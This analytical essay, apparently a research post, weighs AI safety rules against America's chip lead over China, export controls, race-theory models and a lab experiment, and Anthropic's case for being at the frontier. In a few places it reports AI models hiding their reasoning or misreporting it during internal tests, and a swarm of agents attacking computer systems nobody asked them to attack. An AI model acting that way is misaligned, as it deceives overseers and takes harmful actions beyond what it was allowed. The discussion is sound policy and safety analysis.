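Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and Alexander puts their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million. The next big training run might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from staffing, complexity and delay, and suggested 1% overall. He adds another 1% for requirements he expects next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. A 2% increase in costs would reduce America's tenfold advantage to 9.8-fold (10 ÷ 1.02).

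If every tenfold increase in computing power is worth the same one to two years, America would lose three to six days by going from 10 to 9.8, and 8 to 17 months by going from 10 to 2.

Alexander thinks that unrestricted chip exports could do damage on that second scale. His figures come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. It analyzes the B30A, a chip that Nvidia planned to offer China with half the performance of its best chip, at about half the price. The analysis projects that in 2026 American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million top Nvidia chips and Chinese companies 167,000. It assumes that American buyers get three quarters of the chips that China does not buy, and then varies how many China buys.

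| Policy in 2026 | Computing power America adds for each unit China adds |
|---|---|
| Export ban, no smuggling | 31 |
| Export ban, smuggling continues | 11 to 12 |
| Limited B30A sales | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Baseline B30A sales | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Heavy sales by the whole American industry | 0.9 to 1.6 |

Alexander's "10-30x" covers the first two rows, and his "about 2x" is the baseline row. But these ratios count only the chips added in a single year, and chips from earlier years keep working. The Institute for Progress puts America's existing advantage at fivefold, half of Alexander's figure. If America began the year with 5 units to China's 1 and added 6 more (a hypothetical number), it would finish about 9 to 1 ahead under the strict ban and 3 to 1 ahead with baseline sales. That drop from 9 to 3 is smaller than the drop from 31 to 2 in the single-year ratios, although it would grow if the sales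 continued. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how a chip advantage compounds, since more chips mean better products, more revenue and more money for research.

Alexander's comparison holds even with that correction. A safety law would have to make training five times as expensive to do as much damage as a fall from 10 to 2.

The damage from exports also depends on whether China buys the chips, which has so far mattered more than American policy. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that the Trump administration decided in November 2025 against exporting a Blackwell chip such as the B30A. It then turned to the older H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, moved chips of that class from presumed refusal to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*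 (2026). The Institute for Progress had predicted that Chinese restrictions on Nvidia imports would probably be short-lived or narrowed, but Beijing later refused those chips.

Supporters of exports argue that selling chips to China keeps it dependent and takes customers from Huawei, China's main chip designer. The Institute for Progress answers that Huawei cannot meet the demand anyway. Estimates of its 2025 output range from 1% to 4% of American production, and the bottleneck is chipmaking equipment, which export controls also cover. Alexander adds that China has wanted self-sufficiency for decades and would pursue it with or without American chips. He also asks people who say scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive whether America should adopt much stricter safety rules to get the same benefit for its own engineers.

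### What the two percent may leave out

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. It compares safety rules to Facebook's legal department, which employs about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 people. The post argues that those lawyers slow the business by far more than their 2.5% share of the staff, because everyone else has to wait for them and work around them. Safety rules might likewise slow a developer by more than testing's share of its budget.

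Alexander's 1% already includes some allowance for delay, and is ten times what the tests would cost. But he based it on what a few people at laboratories told him, and the critic has no measurement of Facebook's lost speed either. This uncertainty matters because a rule that held up every release by a month would shorten America's lead by at least five times as much as the 2% does when converted into days. Opponents of a safety bill would therefore do better to look for delays it would cause than to add up its costs.

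The critic objects more broadly that Alexander's argument holds only in some possible futures. The critic names five unknowns: how fast AI improves once it can improve itself (takeoff speed), how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment difficulty), how many companies share the best capabilities, how much regulation slows developers, and how soon China can catch up. With four settings for each, there are 1,024 possible worlds. If AI soon improves itself and China is close behind, even a short delay matters, and a rule that slows America could be a disaster. If America's tenfold advantage lasts, a small regulatory burden hardly matters. If progress is gradual and the winner is whoever puts AI to use fastest, the most important rules are those that burden the users of AI.

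Many of the worlds may be very unlikely, so their number alone is not evidence. The critic asked Anthropic's model Claude to choose the probabilities and does not present the result as accurate. The five unknowns also affect different links. Alignment difficulty mostly affects how much it matters who leads, and has little to do with how much a reporting rule slows a company. Regulatory drag and China's timeline directly affect the first link. Takeoff speed affects both, because a week's delay creates a larger gap in capability when progress is fast.

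The critic is right that a small delay could matter in a close race. A delay changes who leads only if it is longer than the leader's margin. If America's final margin were equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve months (an invented range), America would lose the lead in fewer than 2 cases in 100 with a six-day delay, and in about 8 with a month's delay. The safety bills are therefore a serious threat to American leadership only if the race ends very close and the rules cause much more delay than Alexander expects.

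Safety rules might even lengthen the American lead over China. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect their models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. One objection is that laboratories already spend heavily on security and that stolen models do not seem to drive Chinese progress.

Alexander agrees with the critic that some regulation could hurt America more. His example is Colorado's 2024 AI law, which requires institutions that use AI for decisions to check it for discrimination every year. Such a law burdens schools, hospitals and small businesses, and could slow AI adoption without affecting who has the most capable model.

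### A shrinking gap and a tighter ban

Unlike most of these safety rules, export controls have been in force long enough for people to look at what followed. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis writes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to about 2 or 3 months while the United States steadily tightened its controls. He concludes that withholding chips does not preserve a lead and only hurries China towards making its own chips.

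Doctors call this pattern confounding by indication. They tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so an effective drug can look harmful because of who receives it. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 160 of the severe cases and 80 of the mild ones. The drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% among severe cases and from 10% to 5% among mild ones. Of the 240 patients who take it, 68 die, or 28%. Of the 760 who do not, 92 die, or 12%. Although the drug helps both groups, patients who take it die at more than twice the rate of those who do not.

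The same thing can happen over time. If a doctor raises the dose whenever a patient's fever climbs, the dose and the fever will rise together. Similarly, if a government tightens export controls whenever a rival gets closer, tighter controls will coincide with a smaller lead, even if the controls work.

There is some evidence that the United States restricted chip exports in response to China's progress in AI. Transformer recounts that in 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls in October 2022. But some officials also worried about how soon AGI might arrive, and would have wanted controls even if China had been falling behind.

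Confounding by indication means that a narrowing gap cannot show that the controls failed, but such confounding is not evidence that they worked. Measuring their effect requires comparing the actual gap with the gap there would have been if China had been free to buy chips. In his own essay, Graylin complains that Beijing is slowing Chinese laboratories by restricting their purchases of Nvidia chips. If so, American restrictions on those chips presumably slow them too.

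The controls also tightened unevenly. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government has expanded them since 2022 "in fits and starts". In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The H200 decision loosened the controls again in January 2026. If that decision had more to do with Nvidia's lobbying than with China's progress, it could have provided a useful natural experiment, but Beijing prevented this by refusing the chips.

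### How far behind China is

Graylin's figure of two to three months is also lower than most estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months in data running to December 2025, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. His starting point of 12 to 14 months is close to the widest gap Epoch recorded, so the later narrowing looks larger than it would if he had started from the average. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. A Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts the gap at four months.

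The gap does seem to have narrowed in one specialised field. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cyberattack tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Estimates in percentages sound much more dramatic. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6% in June 2026, and by October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

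A gap in scores can shrink while the gap in time stays the same. Suppose American models score 20, 50, 80, 95 and 98 out of 100 on a test, at seven-month intervals, and Chinese models get the same scores seven months later. The gap starts at 30 points, stays at 30, then falls to 15 and then 3, although China is still seven months behind. It shrinks because American models have little room left to improve on that test. The choice of test also matters. The Decoder noted that CAISI's measurements showed the gap widening, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady.

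Which country's models lead can depend on the skill being tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. Within days, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi scored 32.2% for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. CAISI cautions that Kimi's cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

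### Ways around the ban

Chinese developers could have kept up under the controls by copying American models through distillation, using smuggled or stockpiled chips, or renting chips in other countries. They could also have learned to do more with less computing power, as Graylin believes. Each explanation has different implications for policy. If smuggling is responsible, for example, withholding chips may work well, and the government has merely failed to withhold them.

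Smuggling appears to be extensive. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the power draw that the Institute for Progress gives for H200 servers, that is enough for roughly a million H200s. If the figure is even close, Graylin's trend is a poor test of what happens when China is denied these chips, because it obtained many of them anyway. To isolate the effect of smuggling, researchers could check whether Chinese laboratories that train their models in China slow down after a crackdown in Singapore or Malaysia, through which Alexander says many of the chips pass.

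Distillation, which trains a model on a better model's answers, should instead produce a model that is weakest where American models refuse to answer. Kimi K3 fits that pattern, since it is weaker at hacking than at coding and American laboratories restrict help with hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. But Moonshot, the model's developer, may have put less work into hacking than into coding.

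Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, because Chinese researchers publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and American laboratories distil models too. Both facts are compatible with heavy copying. What happens when copying gets harder is better evidence of its importance. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, missed its planned November 2026 release date for its GLM-5.5 model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation.

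Greater efficiency is the explanation that would most trouble supporters of the export controls. If it were right, Chinese models would achieve more than American ones with the same computing power. Alexander says they do not, and that most claims that they do come from miscounting chips.

### The remote-access rule as a test

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may help to measure how much rented chips matter. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The biggest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect should not appear before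 late February 2027.

Simply comparing Chinese releases before and after the rule would repeat the fever-chart problem, because the government acted out of concern about Chinese use of rented chips. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around earlier restrictions.

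A better method is to compare Chinese laboratories that rented chips abroad with those that trained at home. If, to use invented figures, the first group's releases slow by six months and the second group's by two, the rule probably accounts for four months of the first group's delay. Subtracting the second group's delay removes the effect of anything that slowed all the laboratories equally, but the distillation crackdown may have affected some more than others. The laboratories that rent the most chips may also be the most ambitious, and could have been on course to speed up without the rule.

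Moonshot belongs in the first group. Anonymous sources familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more in the worst case, where it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot could shorten the delay by training in China. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects some laboratories to train onshore and use foreign data centres only to run their finished models.

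If the forecast is right, China's lag will grow by less than six months. A developer's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model, and grows by a month every month until the next release. The average lag is therefore three months more than the lag on release day if releases are six months apart, and six months more if they are twelve months apart. If each new Moonshot model were as close to the American frontier on release day as before, doubling the interval from six months to twelve would add three months to the company's average lag, which is at least fifteen times the effect that Alexander's 2% would have on America's lead.

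## What a race model and a laboratory experiment show about winners

Some writers expect the winner of an AI race to be reckless, whichever country or company it is. A race here is a contest in which being first brings an advantage and taking care slows a competitor down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that developing AGI is faster and easier for those who ignore safety, so developers willing to abandon it may get there first. If they are right, a company's win is some evidence that it neglected safety, but it doesn't follow that winning makes a company careless.

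Suppose two equally able teams are racing, and each has a 50% chance of being careless and is otherwise careful. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A careless team beats a careful one 80% of the time, and two teams of the same kind have even chances. Out of 100 such races, about 25 are between two careful teams, 25 are between two careless teams, and 50 are between one of each. Careless teams win 40 of the mixed races and all 25 races between two careless teams. So 65 of the 100 winners are careless, although only half of the teams are.

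Carelessness helps teams win in this example, so learning that a team won should raise the probability that it is careless from 0.5 to 0.65, even though winning doesn't change any team's habits. Carelessness is a confounder because it affects both who wins and how likely a disaster is. If careless winners cause a disaster 30% of the time and careful winners 10% of the time, the chance of disaster after an ordinary race is 23%. If somebody picked the winner at random, half of the winners would be careless, and the chance would be 20%.

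Adding teams strengthens this selection effect even if no team becomes less careful. If a careless team is always four times as likely to win as any careful team in the same race, the share of careless winners rises from 65% with two teams to 71% with three and approaches 80% as the number of teams grows.

### A model in which the winner is the most careful team

The example treats care as a fixed trait, but real teams can decide how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds, where s is the winning team's safety level, so the losers' precautions do not affect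 the risk.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ represents how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. A team can add at most one point to its score by dropping all its precautions, and that point will decide many races if μ is small and few if μ is large.

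Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains esε/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering safety only adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, teams choose total safety.

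If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level depends on its margin Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up would have to lower its own to s − Δ, and its expected payoff would also be s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up, where e is the level of enmity, and this is at least as good as overtaking if s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its margin is large enough. With enmity at 1 and a margin of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. This result formalizes the earlier argument that close races are dangerous.

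In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Strong teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
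| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity and a higher μ both make the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but not when teams know only their own capability and capability matters greatly. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

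Economists who make different assumptions reach different conclusions about how the number of teams affects risk. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), extra players reduce recklessness, and the danger comes mainly from having at least two competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026) instead assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Dividing the pool among more firms then moves resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. A general claim that fewer competitors would be safer therefore needs more support than any one of these models provides.

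The result that ignorance is safest has held up better than the comparison between private and public knowledge, which depends on how much luck affects who wins. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. Luck lets some laggards win after cutting corners, but it also reduces what everyone gains from cutting them. In one of their examples, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a state at least a 65% chance of winning.

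Their historical cases show why secrecy can be dangerous. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own because of that belief. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4.

In all three cases of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner is at least as careful as the losers. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, they all choose the same safety level. When each knows only its own capability, the strongest team wins and is also the most careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that when two teams know each other's capability, the runner-up's safety level is only 1 − e times the leader's.

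The selection effect can therefore run in the opposite direction from the 65% example. When two teams know only their own capability, and e and μ are both 1, the winner causes a disaster 67% of the time. Giving the project to the loser instead at the last moment would raise the figure to 83%, because the loser's precautions are weaker. Choosing between the teams at random would give 75%, so here the ordinary race picks a safer team than a random choice would.

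Choosing the leader at random would produce a 75% chance of disaster only if the teams didn't expect it. If they knew in advance that chance would pick the winner, none of them could gain by cutting corners, so all of them would choose total safety and there would be no chance of disaster.

Whether winners tend to be careless depends largely on how the competitors differ. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity and fear of disaster and differ only in capability, so more capable teams can be careful and still win. In the 65% example, teams are equally capable and differ only in care. Polborn allows players to value the prize differently, but finds that they all end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player most inclined to recklessness. In that model, learning who won would provide no evidence about who was careless. AI companies presumably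 differ in both capability and caution, so theory alone cannot establish whether the winner is likely to have been careless.

### What people did in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In every round, each company chose either Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

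Only a player who won or tied for first could suffer for having played Unsafe. That player risked a setback, which would wipe out their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. In the 60% version, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. A setback did not hurt the other player, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

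Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. But participants played Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions, and their choice of gamble didn't predict their moves.

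The researchers added the 10% version later, and its participants played Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is statistically significant, but they ran the versions on different dates and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the participants in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. The difference may be partly due to who took part, although nationality did not significantly predict Unsafe play.

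The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers had not committed to in advance. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern is that participants tended to play Unsafe after their rival had.

The evidence about position is weaker, and too weak to support the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players were less likely to play Unsafe the further ahead they were, with a coefficient of −0.296 per step (p = 0.048). By that estimate, a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move would have a 43% chance of playing Unsafe with a one-step lead. In the specification that leaves out each player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and is not statistically significant (p = 0.113). The sign also changes with the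 player's own last move. If a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates add up to +0.170, so being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play.

Winners had nevertheless played Unsafe more often than losers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that put AI models through the same race, calculates that the difference among the human players was 16 percentage points. The rules guarantee a difference in this direction. Both players play the same number of rounds, and the only way to finish with more steps is to play Unsafe more often, so every outright winner must have done so, even if the players had chosen their moves by tossing coins.

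An invented five-round race shows how winners can play Unsafe more often overall even if being ahead makes people play Safe.

| Round | Position before the round | Eventual winner plays | Eventual loser plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level | Unsafe | Safe |
| 2 | Winner ahead by half a step | Safe | Unsafe |
| 3 | Level | Unsafe | Safe |
| 4 | Winner ahead by half a step | Safe | Unsafe |
| 5 | Level | Unsafe | Safe |

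In this race, the player who is ahead always plays Safe and the player who is behind always plays Unsafe. Yet the winner plays Unsafe three times and the loser only twice. The winner's total includes the moves that created the lead, while the regression coefficient measures what players do once they are ahead.

We still can't infer from the coefficient what would happen if someone put a player ahead, because the researchers did not assign positions at random. A reckless player is likely to get ahead and also to keep playing Unsafe, which would partly hide any calming effect of a lead. Consistent with this, controlling for the first-round choice, a rough measure of recklessness, moves the coefficient further below zero, though the change is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

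There could also be a bias in the other direction, because players who are behind have usually faced a rival who plays Unsafe, and people seem to copy their rivals. The regressions account for the rival's last move but not for everything the player has seen. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these results as the causal effect of one round's moves on the next. The same problem arises with any real company that loosens its safety commitments after getting ahead.

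### Giving someone the lead at random

A better experiment would assign the lead at random. Each pair could play three ordinary rounds, and then the computer would move one randomly chosen player forward one step and tell both players that the choice was random. Because the choice wouldn't depend on anything the players had done, any systematic difference between the next moves of players who got the bonus and those who didn't would be an effect of position. Comparing these pairs with others that got no bonus would show whether the leaders had become more careful or the followers less careful.

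The first move after the bonus would give the cleanest comparison. Later moves would also reflect the rival's response, which is part of the whole effect of giving a company the lead. The bonus would also break the arithmetical link between winning and playing Unsafe, because a lucky player could win without playing Unsafe more often. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in that first move would require about 400 pairs with a bonus, more than twice the 172 in the regressions.

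People may behave differently with a lead they were given than with one they earned. But unearned leads may be more relevant to policy, since a government also creates one when it subsidises a company or restricts a rival's access to chips.

Researchers can run a stricter test on AI models by showing a model the same race twice and changing only its position. Pham and colleagues used a similar method, which they call fixed-state replay, to test the effect of different wordings, but not of position. In their ordinary races with three to five players, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When prompts described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, to 63% when leading or tied and 50% when last. Replaying the same moments with the positions swapped would show whether those prompts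 change how the model responds to leading, or whether the reversal comes from which copies of the model get ahead.

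## The claim that a safety-focused company should be at the frontier

Anthropic believes that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet it develops AI itself. It calls this "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document that sets out how it wants its models to think and behave. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Being at the frontier means having models about as capable as anyone else's, so several companies can be there at once even though only one can lead.

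In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic, by making the right choices, could leave the world in less danger from AI than if nobody had founded the company. This interventional version of the claim is easier to examine.

Whether a safety-focused company should be at the frontier depends on how much sooner powerful AI arrives because the company exists, how much better the company behaves than whoever it displaces, and how much its conduct changes what rivals and governments do. Good answers to two of these questions can outweigh a bad answer to the third.

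### Who is displaced

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers are equally likely to be the first to build dangerously powerful AI. The fairly careful one would cause a disaster 12% of the time and the reckless one 28% of the time, so the overall chance is 20%. Then a third company enters that would cause a disaster only 10% of the time, and it gets there first in a third of cases. How much it lowers the overall chance of disaster depends on which developer would otherwise have been first in those cases.

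| The new company takes its wins from | New company first | Careful rival first | Reckless rival first | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because it stays out | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 20% |
| The reckless rival | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 14% |
| Both equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 16.7% |
| The careful rival | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 19.3% |

In the last row, the most careful company in the industry wins a third of the time, but the world is barely safer because the company has replaced a developer that was nearly as careful. If its entry also made every developer hurry, adding one percentage point to each one's risk, the world would be slightly worse off than if it had stayed out. If the company took its wins from the reckless rival instead, its entry could add almost six points to each developer's risk and still make the world safer.

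It is hard to say which row fits Anthropic. Its founders came from OpenAI, and Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. These people might otherwise have argued for caution at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Hiring them may make Anthropic more careful and its rivals less careful, which could be worse than the last row. Many customers, however, presumably choose a model for its quality and price, and Anthropic could win them from any rival.

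Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that in early 2026, after Anthropic refused the Defense Department on safety grounds, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. This supports Anthropic's premise that others will supply powerful AI if it does not. But OpenAI already had models to sell. If a company developing new capabilities dropped out, its rivals might need months or years to make up for the lost research.

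### How much better Anthropic behaves

In the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade of the companies it assessed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. OpenAI got a C, and both companies got a D+ for existential safety. If these grades are roughly right, replacing OpenAI with Anthropic at the frontier is a small improvement, and replacing a company with much lower grades would be a larger one.

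Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as reversing their usual roles. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the next month, OpenAI said it would initially limit Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, while Anthropic updated its models to address complaints that included their cost and their readiness to refuse requests.

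Slowing down does not prove that OpenAI was the more careful company. It may have slowed down because it had the more alarming model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He has an obvious interest in drawing attention to a rival's failure, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

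A company can use a model internally while holding back its release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. An unreleased model can still speed up AI development if it helps to build its successors.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) describes debates inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop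 training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

This is evidence that AI is hard to control, a problem both companies face, but it is much weaker evidence about which company is more careful. A company that recruits people who worry about AI can be expected to have many worried employees even if it behaves well, and one whose staff don't worry may not be looking for problems. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security work.

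I think that Anthropic is probably somewhat more careful than its average rival, but that its advantage over OpenAI is too small and uncertain to support the whole argument on its own.

### What it would mean to find a careful company in front

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race. Someone who had expected careful companies to fall behind could conclude either that safety work slows a company down less than they thought, so a careful company can keep up, or that it does slow companies down a lot and Anthropic stopped doing it.

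Suppose there are 200 possible worlds, again with invented numbers. In 100 of them, safety takes few resources, and the company leads in 40. In the other 100, safety takes many resources, and the company leads in 30, including 25 where it got ahead by dropping safeguards. If we learn only that the company leads, the chance that safety takes few resources rises from 50% to 57% (40 of 70), but there is also a 36% chance (25 of 70) that the company is no longer the careful one we had in mind.

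We can't tell from either conclusion whether to help the company. If safety takes few resources, its rivals can adopt it too, so we get the good news in cases where it may matter least who leads. If safety takes a lot of resources, helping could put a company that has abandoned its safeguards further ahead, but it could also relieve the pressure that made the company abandon them. The outcome depends on what the help is and how the company responds to it.

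Anthropic reports that one set of safeguards it introduced placed a reasonable burden on its operations. Those safeguards were aimed mainly at keeping people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards it expected to need for more capable models would have been more burdensome, and in February 2026 it withdrew the pledge that would have required them.

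### The pledge to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the pledge, made in September 2023, as a public promise not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable. The policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

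Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced Version 3.0. Its tests could not reliably show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had also acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, one company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest of its own security standards "currently not possible".

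The main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

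Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, at first saw the update rather negatively and later more favourably. They point out that the old policy had always contained an escape clause. In the first version, it applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also say the old pledge gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to stop. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in force.

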